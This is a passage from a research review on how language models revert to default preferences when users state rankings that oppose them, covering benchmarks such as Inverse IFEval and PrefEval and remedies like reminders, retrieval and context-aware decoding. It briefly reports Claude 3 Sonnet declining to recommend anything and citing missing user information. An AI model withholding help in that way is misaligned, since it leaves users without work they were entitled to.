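They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to override. Models almost always did better with these than with flipped labels, by as much as 74 percentage points for one mid-sized model on film reviews. That model could learn a new rule from examples but had trouble when the rule contradicted an old one. The dorin and mavel control is meant to detect this pattern.

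Besides size, training also affected the results. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, but Flan-PaLM, the versions further trained to follow instructions, never fell below chance. Such training doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 also belongs to a family trained on instructions. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored much of the lost ability, although none of the training examples had flipped labels.

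Small models still had difficulty two years later. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters. After eight examples with flipped labels, Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped label for about 52% of film reviews, about the same as guessing. The paper also reports that models overrode the usual labels in 0% of cases, but it counts an override only if an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

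Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9. To add 27 and 62, a model adds 7 and 2, writes 0 and carries 1, then does the same with 2, 6 and the carried 1, which gives 100. The usual base-10 answer is 89. GPT-4 was right 100% of the time in base 10 but 23.4% of the time in base 9, although it could name the next number in base 9 90% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning raised its addition accuracy to 38.6%, and adding 16 worked examples raised it to 88.4%.

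A task based on the card game SET resembles the reporter's request more closely. Three cards normally form a set if their colours are all the same or all different, and likewise their shapes, shadings and numbers. Wu and colleagues changed only the rule for numbers, so that exactly two of the three had to match. GPT-4 therefore had to reverse one rule and keep the other three, just as a booking agent must reverse its default on ratings but keep its default on price for a reporter who wants a low rating and a low price.

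GPT-4 was evidently much better at checking cards against an inverted rule than at choosing a card by it. Given two cards, it found the third card needed to complete a set 100% of the time under the usual rule but 21% under the inverted one, or 61% with step-by-step reasoning. When it was given all three cards and reasoned about them, it could tell whether they formed a set under the inverted rule 96% of the time. Part of the drop in finding the third card may come from the search itself, because the inverted rule allows two possible numbers for the missing card instead of one.

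Current reasoning models should have no trouble with base 9 or SET, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Smaller models trained to reason still had this difficulty, however. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that when a problem's premises contradicted the models' prior knowledge, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

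### Inverse IFEval

For larger models, the most detailed evidence concerns how they habitually answer. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists conventions found in the example answers that developers use to train models after the initial stage. These answers are usually correct, tidy and well formatted. The paper presents eight types of question that require a model to break such conventions.

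Experts wrote the first questions for each type, and the researchers kept only those that every reviewer approved. Several language models then generated more questions in the same style, and software and experts removed the weak ones. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Other language models grade the answers. The researchers chose the best judge for each type and improved its instructions, which raised the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98%, measured against scores that experts had checked.

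The table gives English scores, in percent, for OpenAI's o3-high, which did best of the 22 models, and for the Thinking and Instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Only the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B reasons at length before it answers.

| Type | Example | o3-high | Qwen3 Thinking | Qwen3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice sum with no correct option | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
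| Intentional flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or paragraphs | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Answer ten easy questions, only five of them correctly | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
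| Misleadingly familiar problem | Give two runners' speeds on a 400-metre path, then ask how far each ran | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Instruction changed midway | Ask several questions, then cancel all but the last | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | Name a novel's author according to a passage that gives the wrong one | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Overall | | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

Only some of these types are reversals. Intentional flaws and deliberately wrong answers resemble the reporter's request most, because the user asks for something people normally consider worse. English scores for deliberately wrong answers ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 93.9% for o3-mini. When a user told ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Thinking to get only one of five easy questions right, it answered all five correctly.

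Question correction is different because the user never asks the model to break a habit. In one example, a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and it weighs 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. The empty cup must weigh 75 grams, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude 4 Opus calculated 75, noted that the question might be faulty, and chose 45 as a reasonable middle value.

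Thinking helped more than size did. Averaged over both languages, the Instruct version of Qwen3 scored 30.9% with 30 billion parameters and 41.8% with 235 billion. The Thinking versions scored 55.4% and 62.4%, so the smaller model with thinking beat the larger one without it. The Instruct and Thinking versions are separate models, so differences in training may account for some of this gap. But Doubao-Seed-1.6, which can switch thinking on and off, also scored highest with it on.

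However, thinking lowered scores on question correction for both sizes of Qwen3 and in both languages. Judging by the cup example, this may be because a model that reasons at length finds the fault in the question but then concludes that it still has to pick one of the options.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models already have most of the ability they need. When they took the best of 32 answers to each question, four of the five models they tested scored close to 90% or higher. This is weak evidence of reliability on a single attempt, which is usually all a booking agent gets. A model that succeeded on only 7% of independent attempts would still produce at least one good answer in 32 about 90% of the time.

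The best newer models score a little higher than the best average in the original paper, which was about 76%. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3% for Seed1.8, 78.9% for GPT-5 High and 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the results ByteDance Seed published with its Seed2.0 models, nine models scored between 69.3% and 80.9%. Some of the rise may come from changes in how ByteDance ran or graded the test, since GPT-5 High and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 3 to 4 points higher in the model card than in the original paper.

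### Measuring the habit first

Inverse IFEval assumes that models have the habits it tests them on overriding. A model that rarely comments short pieces of code will pass the "no comments" questions without having to override a habit. That could be why Qwen3 Instruct did so well on these questions and badly on most others.

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) checked what coding agents do without a given rule. They removed rules from tasks, ran the tasks on nine model versions, and marked the rules that opposed what the agents did. Where these runs gave no usable evidence, they relied on their own judgement. They then tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks. The table shows how often six of these models followed all the applicable rules, and how often they followed the rules that opposed a default.

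| Model | All rules | Rules that oppose a default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |

All 12 models scored lower on rules that opposed a default than on all rules combined, by 5.8 points on average. Just over half the verdicts in the "all rules" column come from these rules, so the gap with the remaining rules is larger, about 12 points on average. However, rules that oppose defaults may also be harder for other reasons, and a default that Huang and colleagues observed in one model may not hold in another. *ReFormBench* (2026) avoids the second problem for formatting by looking at each model's own unprompted answer and asking for changes to it.

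Completing the task may be the strongest habit in these studies. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects that restrict contributions made with AI. Some rules required an agent to refuse the work or hand it off, and no agent did either unprompted. Most never opened the file that contained the rules. Even when the researchers quoted the prohibition in the prompt, three agents never refused, and the fourth, running GPT-5.5, refused 10% of the time. Those rules came from the project rather than the user, so the result is weak evidence of how agents treat a user's own preferences.

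Models that grade answers can also fail to apply a reversed criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge medical answers against a criterion and then against its reverse. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. In most of the other cases, it found that the answer failed both criteria. That verdict could sometimes be correct, or could reflect faults in the reversed criteria, which another small model had written. When the researchers reversed the answer instead, the judge correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs, so its problem was not specific to reversed criteria.

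### Why the studies disagree about size and reasoning

Some of the disagreement about model size comes from how its effect is measured. A more capable model can follow more reversed rules than a weaker one, yet its score can drop just as much when a rule opposes its defaults. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 78.6% of the rules that opposed a default and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, followed 71.9%, but both scored about 7 points lower on those rules than on all rules. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that size helps is about how often models follow reversals, so larger models may still be just as influenced by their defaults.

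Performance also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues asked models to place objects on a map after swapping both north with south and east with west. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% on the ordinary map to 9% on the swapped one, while that of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%. The researchers suggest that the two models may have seen different conventions in training. They also cite earlier work in which larger models relied more on their training text when a task contradicted it. In the study of open-source contributions, agents with more capable models were no better overall at following the rules.

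Training can matter more than size. The largest PaLM and Flan-PaLM models both have 540 billion parameters, but only PaLM could follow flipped labels. Too few current models have been compared this way to predict how a new one will behave from its size.

Reasoning seems to help most when the model can check its answer against the instruction, for example by counting typos or looking for bullet points in a draft. In English, the Thinking version of Qwen3 scored about 36 points higher than the Instruct version, both when asked for unusual formatting and when asked for deliberately wrong answers. Reversals that call for more judgement may benefit less. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026), models had to identify the slant of a news text and reverse it without changing the facts. They were better at identifying the slant than reversing it, and switching on their built-in reasoning hardly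 changed the result.

Reasoning helped GPT-4 add in base 9 but lowered its accuracy in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), models predicted the effects of 40 real policies, and step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points when the effect was obvious but by only 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive. Those questions tested knowledge of research findings rather than how well models follow instructions, and people often disagreed about which effects were counter-intuitive.

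### What this means for someone who wants a low rating

The inverted SET rule most resembles the reporter's request in structure, and the request for deliberately wrong answers most resembles it in what the user wants. Both tests suggest that a model may understand a reversal and still choose in the familiar direction, especially if it answers without reasoning. Giving deliberately wrong answers may be harder for a model than choosing badly rated hotels, because developers train models to be accurate but probably haven't trained them specifically to avoid such hotels.

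The reporter's request is also easy to check. A current reasoning model only has to write down the ratings and find the lowest, so it should usually get a short list right. Mistakes are more likely when an agent answers without reasoning first, or when it has to judge hotels from written reviews and so reverse its usual idea of a good stay. This is an inference from other tasks, as none of these experiments involved choosing a hotel.

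Flipped labels are more relevant when a reporter has booked several badly rated hotels but never states the preference. The agent would then have to learn the reversal from examples, and might instead infer that the reporter has a low budget. A plain statement removes that ambiguity, but its wording could still matter. "A low rating comes first" contains most of the familiar phrase "rating comes first", whereas "book the hotel with the lowest rating" does not. If half-following is the main cause of failure, a model should choose the better-rated hotel less often with the second wording. A tester could check this by trying both wordings on the same pairs of hotels.

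## Keeping a stated ranking in force: long conversations and remedies

A user who says "price before rating" may ask about museums, trains and a work email before asking for a booking. In most of the experiments so far, the choice came soon after the stated preference. When other messages come between them, the model can stop following the ranking and return to its default.

This hurts some users more than others. The invented model from the test results picks hotel B 84% of the time with no ranking, 97% when the user puts rating first and 45% when the user puts price first. If the ranking's effect, *r*, shrinks to zero during a long conversation, the model picks hotel B 84% of the time for both users. Accuracy falls by 13 points for the user who put rating first, but by 39 points, from 55% to 16%, for the user who put price first and should get the other hotel. A tester who tried only congruent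 rankings would miss most of this loss.

### How quickly preferences fade

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called PrefEval to measure this. It pairs 1,000 user preferences with questions whose generic answers would probably conflict with them. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where most recommendations would include jazz. Between the preference and the question, the researchers insert up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversations that real people had with chatbots.

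PrefEval comes close to testing rankings that contradict a model's defaults, because the usual answer should conflict with the user's stated preference. But it did not measure what each model would have recommended without the preference, and the preferences are individual tastes, not rankings.

When the user stated the preference in one plain sentence, six models followed it about 80% of the time at first, but less than 30% of the time after five unrelated exchanges. After ten exchanges, or about 3,000 tokens, most followed it less than 10% of the time. The table shows how three stronger models did on restaurant questions, with and without a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences.

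| Model | 10 exchanges | 10 exchanges, reminder | 300 exchanges | 300 exchanges, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

These models wrote their own recommendations. Booking a hotel is more like answering PrefEval's multiple-choice version, in which one of four options fits the preference and the other three conflict with it. After ten exchanges, the original six models still chose correctly 42% to 74% of the time without a reminder.

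Those scores may be too high, though. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite similar questions without the conversation, and it answered 56.3% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options tend to contain it, so the right one stands out. PrefEval's options have the same structure, so models may also answer some of its questions correctly without using the user's preference.

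Guo and colleagues also tested newer models, with conversation histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens for each of 100 invented users. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all scored lower each time the history grew, from 2,000 to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000 tokens. The two GPT-5 models scored lower still when the total stayed at 142,000 tokens but much of the unrelated talk was moved to the end, so the distance between the preference and the question affects the scores as well as the total length.

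In these tests, users revealed their preferences only through remarks spread over several sessions. GPT-5 and most of the stronger models scored higher when users stated their preferences outright, so a directly stated ranking should last longer than these results suggest. The results in *Remembered as Brief* (2026) are also more encouraging. In most of the models tested, a stored preference buried in a long memory kept at least half of its effect, and in Gemini it kept 49%.

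### Forgotten, or remembered and unused

A model that books hotel B after a long conversation may no longer have access to the user's ranking, or it may still have access but follow its default instead. PrefEval sorts errors into four categories that partly separate these cases. The hotel examples in the table are invented.

| Error | What the answer does | Example for a user who put price first |
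|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Breaks the preference without mentioning it | "I recommend hotel B." |
| Inconsistent | States the preference correctly, then breaks it | "Since price comes first for you, I recommend hotel B." |
| Hallucinated | Attributes a false preference to the user and breaks the real one | "Since you care most about comfort, I recommend hotel B." |
| Unhelpful | Recommends nothing useful | "I don't know what matters to you." |

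An inconsistent answer is good evidence that the model remembered the preference but didn't act on it. An unaware answer could mean that the model forgot the preference or that it remembered but didn't act on it. When the models had no help, unaware answers were the most common error after ten exchanges.

The reminder contains no information about what the user likes, so if it corrects an answer, the model must still have been able to find the preference. After ten exchanges, the reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%, which means that most of its failures came from not using a preference it could still find. After 300 exchanges, the same reminder did not help Gemini or Claude, as one would expect if they could no longer find the preference. But o1-preview could still find it after 103,000 tokens.

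Reminders and other prompting methods reduced errors in which models overlooked the user's preference, but did not eliminate mistakes. Some models then stated the preference but violated it, or invented a different one. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to recommend anything, citing a lack of information about the user.

In a hotel test, the tester can repeat the booking request at several distances from where the user stated the ranking. At each distance, the tester can also ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the user put price or rating first. If the model still answers "price" but books the more expensive hotel B more often as the conversation grows, it can report the ranking but is misapplying it. A reminder can't help with that, so the right remedy depends on the result.

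### Repeating the ranking before the choice

The simplest remedy is to repeat the ranking in the message that asks for the booking, so the model does not have to find it earlier in the conversation. This does more than PrefEval's reminder, which told the model to consider the preference but did not repeat it.

Software can repeat a stated preference through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a separate program searches the conversation for the exchanges most similar to the current question and copies them into the prompt. With retrieval, the six models Zhao and colleagues tested chose the right one of four options 80% to 97% of the time after ten exchanges. In written answers, retrieval worked best for most models, though the plain reminder matched or beat it for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B. The reminder also beat more elaborate prompts with examples of step-by-step reasoning.

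In Guo and colleagues' test with 142,000 tokens of history, the reminder added only about 35 tokens to a prompt of nearly 147,000. For the two GPT-5 models, it improved answers about as much as retrieval did, although retrieval was better at 247,000 tokens. Weaker models already needed retrieval at the shorter length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote longer answers after a reminder, averaging 931 tokens instead of 638.

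An assistant can also save preferences outside the conversation. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) reports that unrelated messages lowered PrefEval results by 6% with a stored profile, 13% with retrieval and 20% with methods that relied on reasoning. Guo and colleagues compared retrieval with Mem0, a system that extracts and stores facts about the user. Mem0 scored clearly higher on awareness of preferences that users had only hinted at (4.29 against 3.70 out of 5). For plainly stated preferences the scores were nearly equal (4.48 and 4.45), so a stated ranking gains little from the more complicated system.

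Saving a preference doesn't guarantee that a model will select it when it applies. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol with file-based memory chose the right preference about how to express its replies 50% to 87.5% of the time, depending on the user.

Zhao and colleagues also found that Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first preference more often when the user later stated others on unrelated topics. In a separate test, a preference had more influence when the user had stated a conflicting one earlier. They suspect that the extra statements make the model attend more to preferences in general. But Lu and colleagues found that models often apply remembered preferences where they don't belong, so it is safer to repeat only the ranking the user gave for this booking than everything in memory.

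Repeating the ranking can't help further once it is next to the question. Gemma 2 9B had the user's preferences written out in its prompt and still chose flights with close to chance accuracy.

### Replacing vague words with numbers

Some failures happen because the model treats the ranking as weaker than the user meant. "Price first" lets the model decide how much a better rating should count, whereas with "no more than $100", only hotel A qualifies among the three at $90, $105 and $140. The shopping agents of 2025 rarely broke an explicit budget, and a dollar cap closed most of the price gap between wealthy and poor users for the more capable models. But nobody seems to have given the same model the same preference both in vague words and as a number, so it is unknown how much the number helps.

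An exchange rate is more flexible than a limit. Suppose the user says one rating point is worth $20. Hotel C costs $15 more than A, and its extra 0.6 points are worth $12, so A is still the better choice. At $30 a point, they are worth $18 and C wins. Hotel B loses at both rates because its extra point costs $50.

Few users will volunteer such a figure, but an assistant can ask, "Would you pay $15 more for a 4.2 instead of a 3.6?" The assistant can use the answer to choose between A and C, which it can't do from "price matters most" alone.

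Unlike a ranking, a limit can also rule out every option. If the user sets a maximum of $80, none of the three hotels qualifies and the agent has to go back to the user. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five models as shopping and travel agents for simulated users. The models did reasonably well when users left out preferences, but had trouble when a requirement was impossible or when the user formed a new preference after seeing an option. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in less than 30% of tasks. Prompting the agents to reason before each step about what they didn't know made no real difference.

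A user can guard against this by giving both a limit and a ranking, as in "under $80 if possible, and otherwise the cheapest". The ranking then still applies when the limit rules out every hotel.

### Checking a draft against the ranking

A model can also draft an answer, check it against the user's preference and revise it, but in PrefEval this worked less well than a plain reminder. On the multiple-choice questions, the Claude models and Mixtral 8x7B scored lower with this self-criticism than with no help. When these models could not find the preference, they tended to invent one and switch to another option at random. A model therefore needs a reliable copy of the ranking to check its draft against.

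*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes Pref-Aligner, which divides the work between two agents. The first answers the question without seeing the preference. The second receives that answer and the preference, and edits the answer only if necessary. The researchers tested it on factual multiple-choice questions, with preferences such as how concise the explanation should be. They took the questions a model could answer correctly without a preference, and counted an error if the model got the answer wrong or ignored the preference once one was added.

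| Model | Error with the preference in the prompt | Error with Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6% | 6.8% |

For Llama 3 70B, the share of answers that became factually wrong fell from 5.6% to 1.1%, but this requires a second agent to work on every answer.

This design suits preferences that should change only how the model explains its answer, but a ranking is supposed to change the answer itself. If the first agent never sees "price before rating", it will draft a recommendation for its default, hotel B, and an editor told to make light changes may just add a sentence saying B is good value. Okite and colleagues did not test choices of this kind, so their figures give little evidence of how well Pref-Aligner would prevent reversion.

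For a booking, it makes more sense to give the first agent the ranking and use the second step for a narrow check, such as whether any hotel on the list costs less than the recommended one. GPT-4's results with the inverted SET rule suggest that such checks may be easier for models than making the choice. When the prices are in a table, a line of code can do the check reliably.

### Training on preferences

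Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, can make a model follow preferences without a reminder. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer PrefEval questions with the reminder and no unrelated messages. They then trained it to give the same answers without the reminder, in conversations with up to ten unrelated exchanges added. On topics outside its training, the trained model followed preferences better than the original model did with retrieval. The training also helped in conversations with 70 unrelated exchanges. It increased the model's attention to the part of the conversation containing the preference by up to about 5%.

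The model had learned from answers it could already give when prompted, so this training mainly taught it to use a preference unprompted. A model that remembers a ranking but can't apply it needs something closer to Bayesian teaching, which improved Gemma's choices of flights.

Training on preference data does not always help. Okite and colleagues tested Janus-7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained on a large collection of preferences. Its rate of failing to follow relevant preferences was 8% higher than the original model's, and its combined error rate of 34% was the highest of the models they compared. Irrelevant preferences in the prompt also made it get more facts wrong, which hardly happened with the other models.

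PrefEval's training examples carry a similar risk. The preference always applies to the final question, so a model trained only on such examples might learn to apply every preference it finds. For rankings, developers could include examples that show the same two hotels under opposite rankings, and others where an old ranking was meant for a different trip. A model that always booked the cheaper hotel or always used the stored preference would then get some of these examples wrong.

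*RPMem* (2026) stores preferences in a trained memory instead of the prompt. In one example, it compares two conversation histories that differed only in what the user had said about learning materials. After ten unrelated exchanges, Qwen3-8B recommended audiobooks to one user and printed books to the other, whichever option came first, and its answer to a question about car rental stayed the same. This is only one example, but changing only the preference is the right way to show that the memory affected the choice.

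### Letting ordinary code rank the options

If a model can report a user's ranking but doesn't choose by it, a developer can have the model translate the user's words into weights and have an ordinary program score the options and make the choice. In the flight experiment, this raised accuracy from 38% to 62% when Gemma had the preferences in its prompt. External scoring can't restore information the model loses when it reads the preferences.

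Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, describe a system of this kind called LISTEN-U. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the user's request and a definition of each attribute, and writes down a weight for each attribute that has a numerical value.
2. A program rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds up the results and finds the option with the highest total.
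3. The model sees the full description of that option, including its real price and other details, and revises the weights.
4. The program scores all the options again, and the last two steps repeat.

With only hotels A and B on the list, weights of 0.6 for price and 0.4 for rating give A a total of 0.60 and B a total of 0.40, so the program books A. But if the model translates "price before rating" into 0.4 for price and 0.6 for rating, because most travellers care about quality, the totals swap and the program books B. The program calculates correctly, but the user still gets the model's default because the weights reflect it.

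At least the mistake is now visible, so the program can reject any weights that put rating above price, or show them to the user before it books. That check is enough for two hotels but not for a longer list. With the $400 hotel included, 60/40 weights selected B. For a strict ranking, the developer can drop the weights and have the model write "price, lowest first; then rating, highest first", which the program would use to sort the list. For the reporter, the model would write "rating, lowest first", so a failed reversal would be just as easy to spot. Jovine and colleagues did not test this version.

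The default could also return in the third step. After seeing hotel A's rating of 3.6, a model may give ratings more weight, and after a few rounds the program would book B. Jovine and colleagues did not test for this, but one of their checks gives some reason to worry. They removed the user's request from the prompt and left only the model's assigned role and the definitions of the attributes. Llama 3.3 70B generally made worse selections, as a model that relies on the request should. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removing the request made no clear difference in most cases, so its choices may have rested largely on its own assumptions. However, many of the requests were for things most people want, such as direct flights, which a model could guess. Repeating the check with rankings that contradict the model's defaults would be much more informative.

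The researchers tested the system on four tasks, from choosing among 77 pairs of headphones to choosing among 4,938 university exam timetables. For each task, an experienced person wrote a request and then ranked the best options. LISTEN-U generally did at least as well as having the model rank the whole list at once, but it had trouble with hard limits. A weighted sum lets a strength in one attribute make up for a failure in another, so headphones with too short a battery life can still win. When the researchers replaced the strict headphone requirements with softer preferences, LISTEN-U improved considerably. A second version, in which the model picks winners from small batches and then picks a winner among those, did about equally well with both requests. A program could avoid the problem by removing options that break a limit before scoring the rest.

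Four other people also read the requests and searched the same lists with tools for sorting and filtering. Their first choices were often not among the options the original person had ranked. No scoring program can recover what the user left out of the request, and a program can't use an attribute such as quietness unless someone has turned it into a number. LISTEN-U also calls the model repeatedly, for 25 rounds in the main experiments, although a simple ranking of price and rating should need only one.

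### Amplifying the ranking's effect

*Context-aware decoding* changes how a model turns its internal scores into an answer. Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to make models follow the document in a knowledge conflict. The model scores each possible next word twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. Applied to a ranking, the formula is:

adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the ranking − *a* × score without the ranking

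The number *a* sets the strength, and when it is zero the model behaves as usual. The table shows an invented case with *a* = 1, in which the model answers with the name of a hotel.

| | Hotel A (cheaper) | Hotel B (better rated) |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the ranking | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Score with the ranking | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Adjusted score | 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 2 × 1.4 − 2.2 = 0.6 |

The ranking narrows B's lead over A from 2.0 to 0.4, and the adjustment then puts A ahead by 1.2. If A and B are the only possible answers, the adjustment lowers the chance of booking B from 60% to 23%.

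The choice model shows why this works. B's lead is *d* without the ranking and *d* − *r* with it. The formula then gives an adjusted lead of *d* − (1 + *a*) × *r*, so the method leaves the default unchanged and multiplies the effect of the ranking by 1 + *a*. For the invented model that reverts to its default 45% of the time, *a* = 1 would cut reversion to about 12%, and *a* = 1.5 to about 5%.

Using the method to choose between options under a stated ranking is an extrapolation, but two studies have tested the same formula on related problems. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) applied it to stated tastes, with prompts such as "I like comedy movies, tell me about Blade Runner 2049". Fifteen people rated the answers, and their ratings for personalisation rose with the strength of the adjustment (a correlation of 0.67). But they were judging descriptions of films, and a more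 personalised description is not necessarily a better choice. *CoSteer* (2025), a later method that also adjusts answers as the model writes them, improved results on four preference tasks.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tested instructions that oppose a model's defaults. Told to answer maths problems like a weak student, Qwen 2.5 14B still got 91% right. Steering at a strength of 1 lowered its accuracy to 31.5%, and a strength of 2 lowered it to 11%. But a strength of 2 also lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 75.5% when the model was told to answer like a strong student, an instruction that was supposed to preserve its ability.

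Dong and colleagues also told models to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. At a strength of 2, Llama 3.1 8B refused 81% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18%, but accepted only 44% of on-topic questions, down from 99%. It did better when the second set of scores came from a prompt that described the unwanted behaviour, answering every question. It then accepted 97% of on-topic questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones, but it refused hardly any off-topic questions that were disguised as on-topic. For hotels, the equivalent would be to compare the user's ranking with an instruction to book whatever most guests prefer.

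The method can over-correct for a ranking too. Suppose a user says that price matters slightly more than usual, and hotel B is still the right choice. The scores could be the same as those in the table, with B ahead by 0.4, and the adjustment would wrongly switch the booking to A. A ranking may have a small effect because the model gave it too little weight or because the user meant it mildly, and the formula treats both cases alike.

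It also strengthens mistakes. If the invented model only partly follows the reporter's request for a low rating, and so books B 97% of the time, *a* = 1 would raise that to more than 99%. A developer should therefore choose the strength by testing it on pairs of hotels with known right answers, including mild preferences and reversals.

Both studies found that the method roughly doubles the computation, since the model scores every word twice. The method also needs access to those scores, which many commercial models don't provide in full. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a strength between 0.5 and 1. He and colleagues report numerical problems at strengths of about 4 and above, and are unsure how well their version works with long inputs. The method multiplies the effect the ranking already has, which may be almost zero in a long conversation, so a developer would still have to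 repeat the ranking just before the choice.
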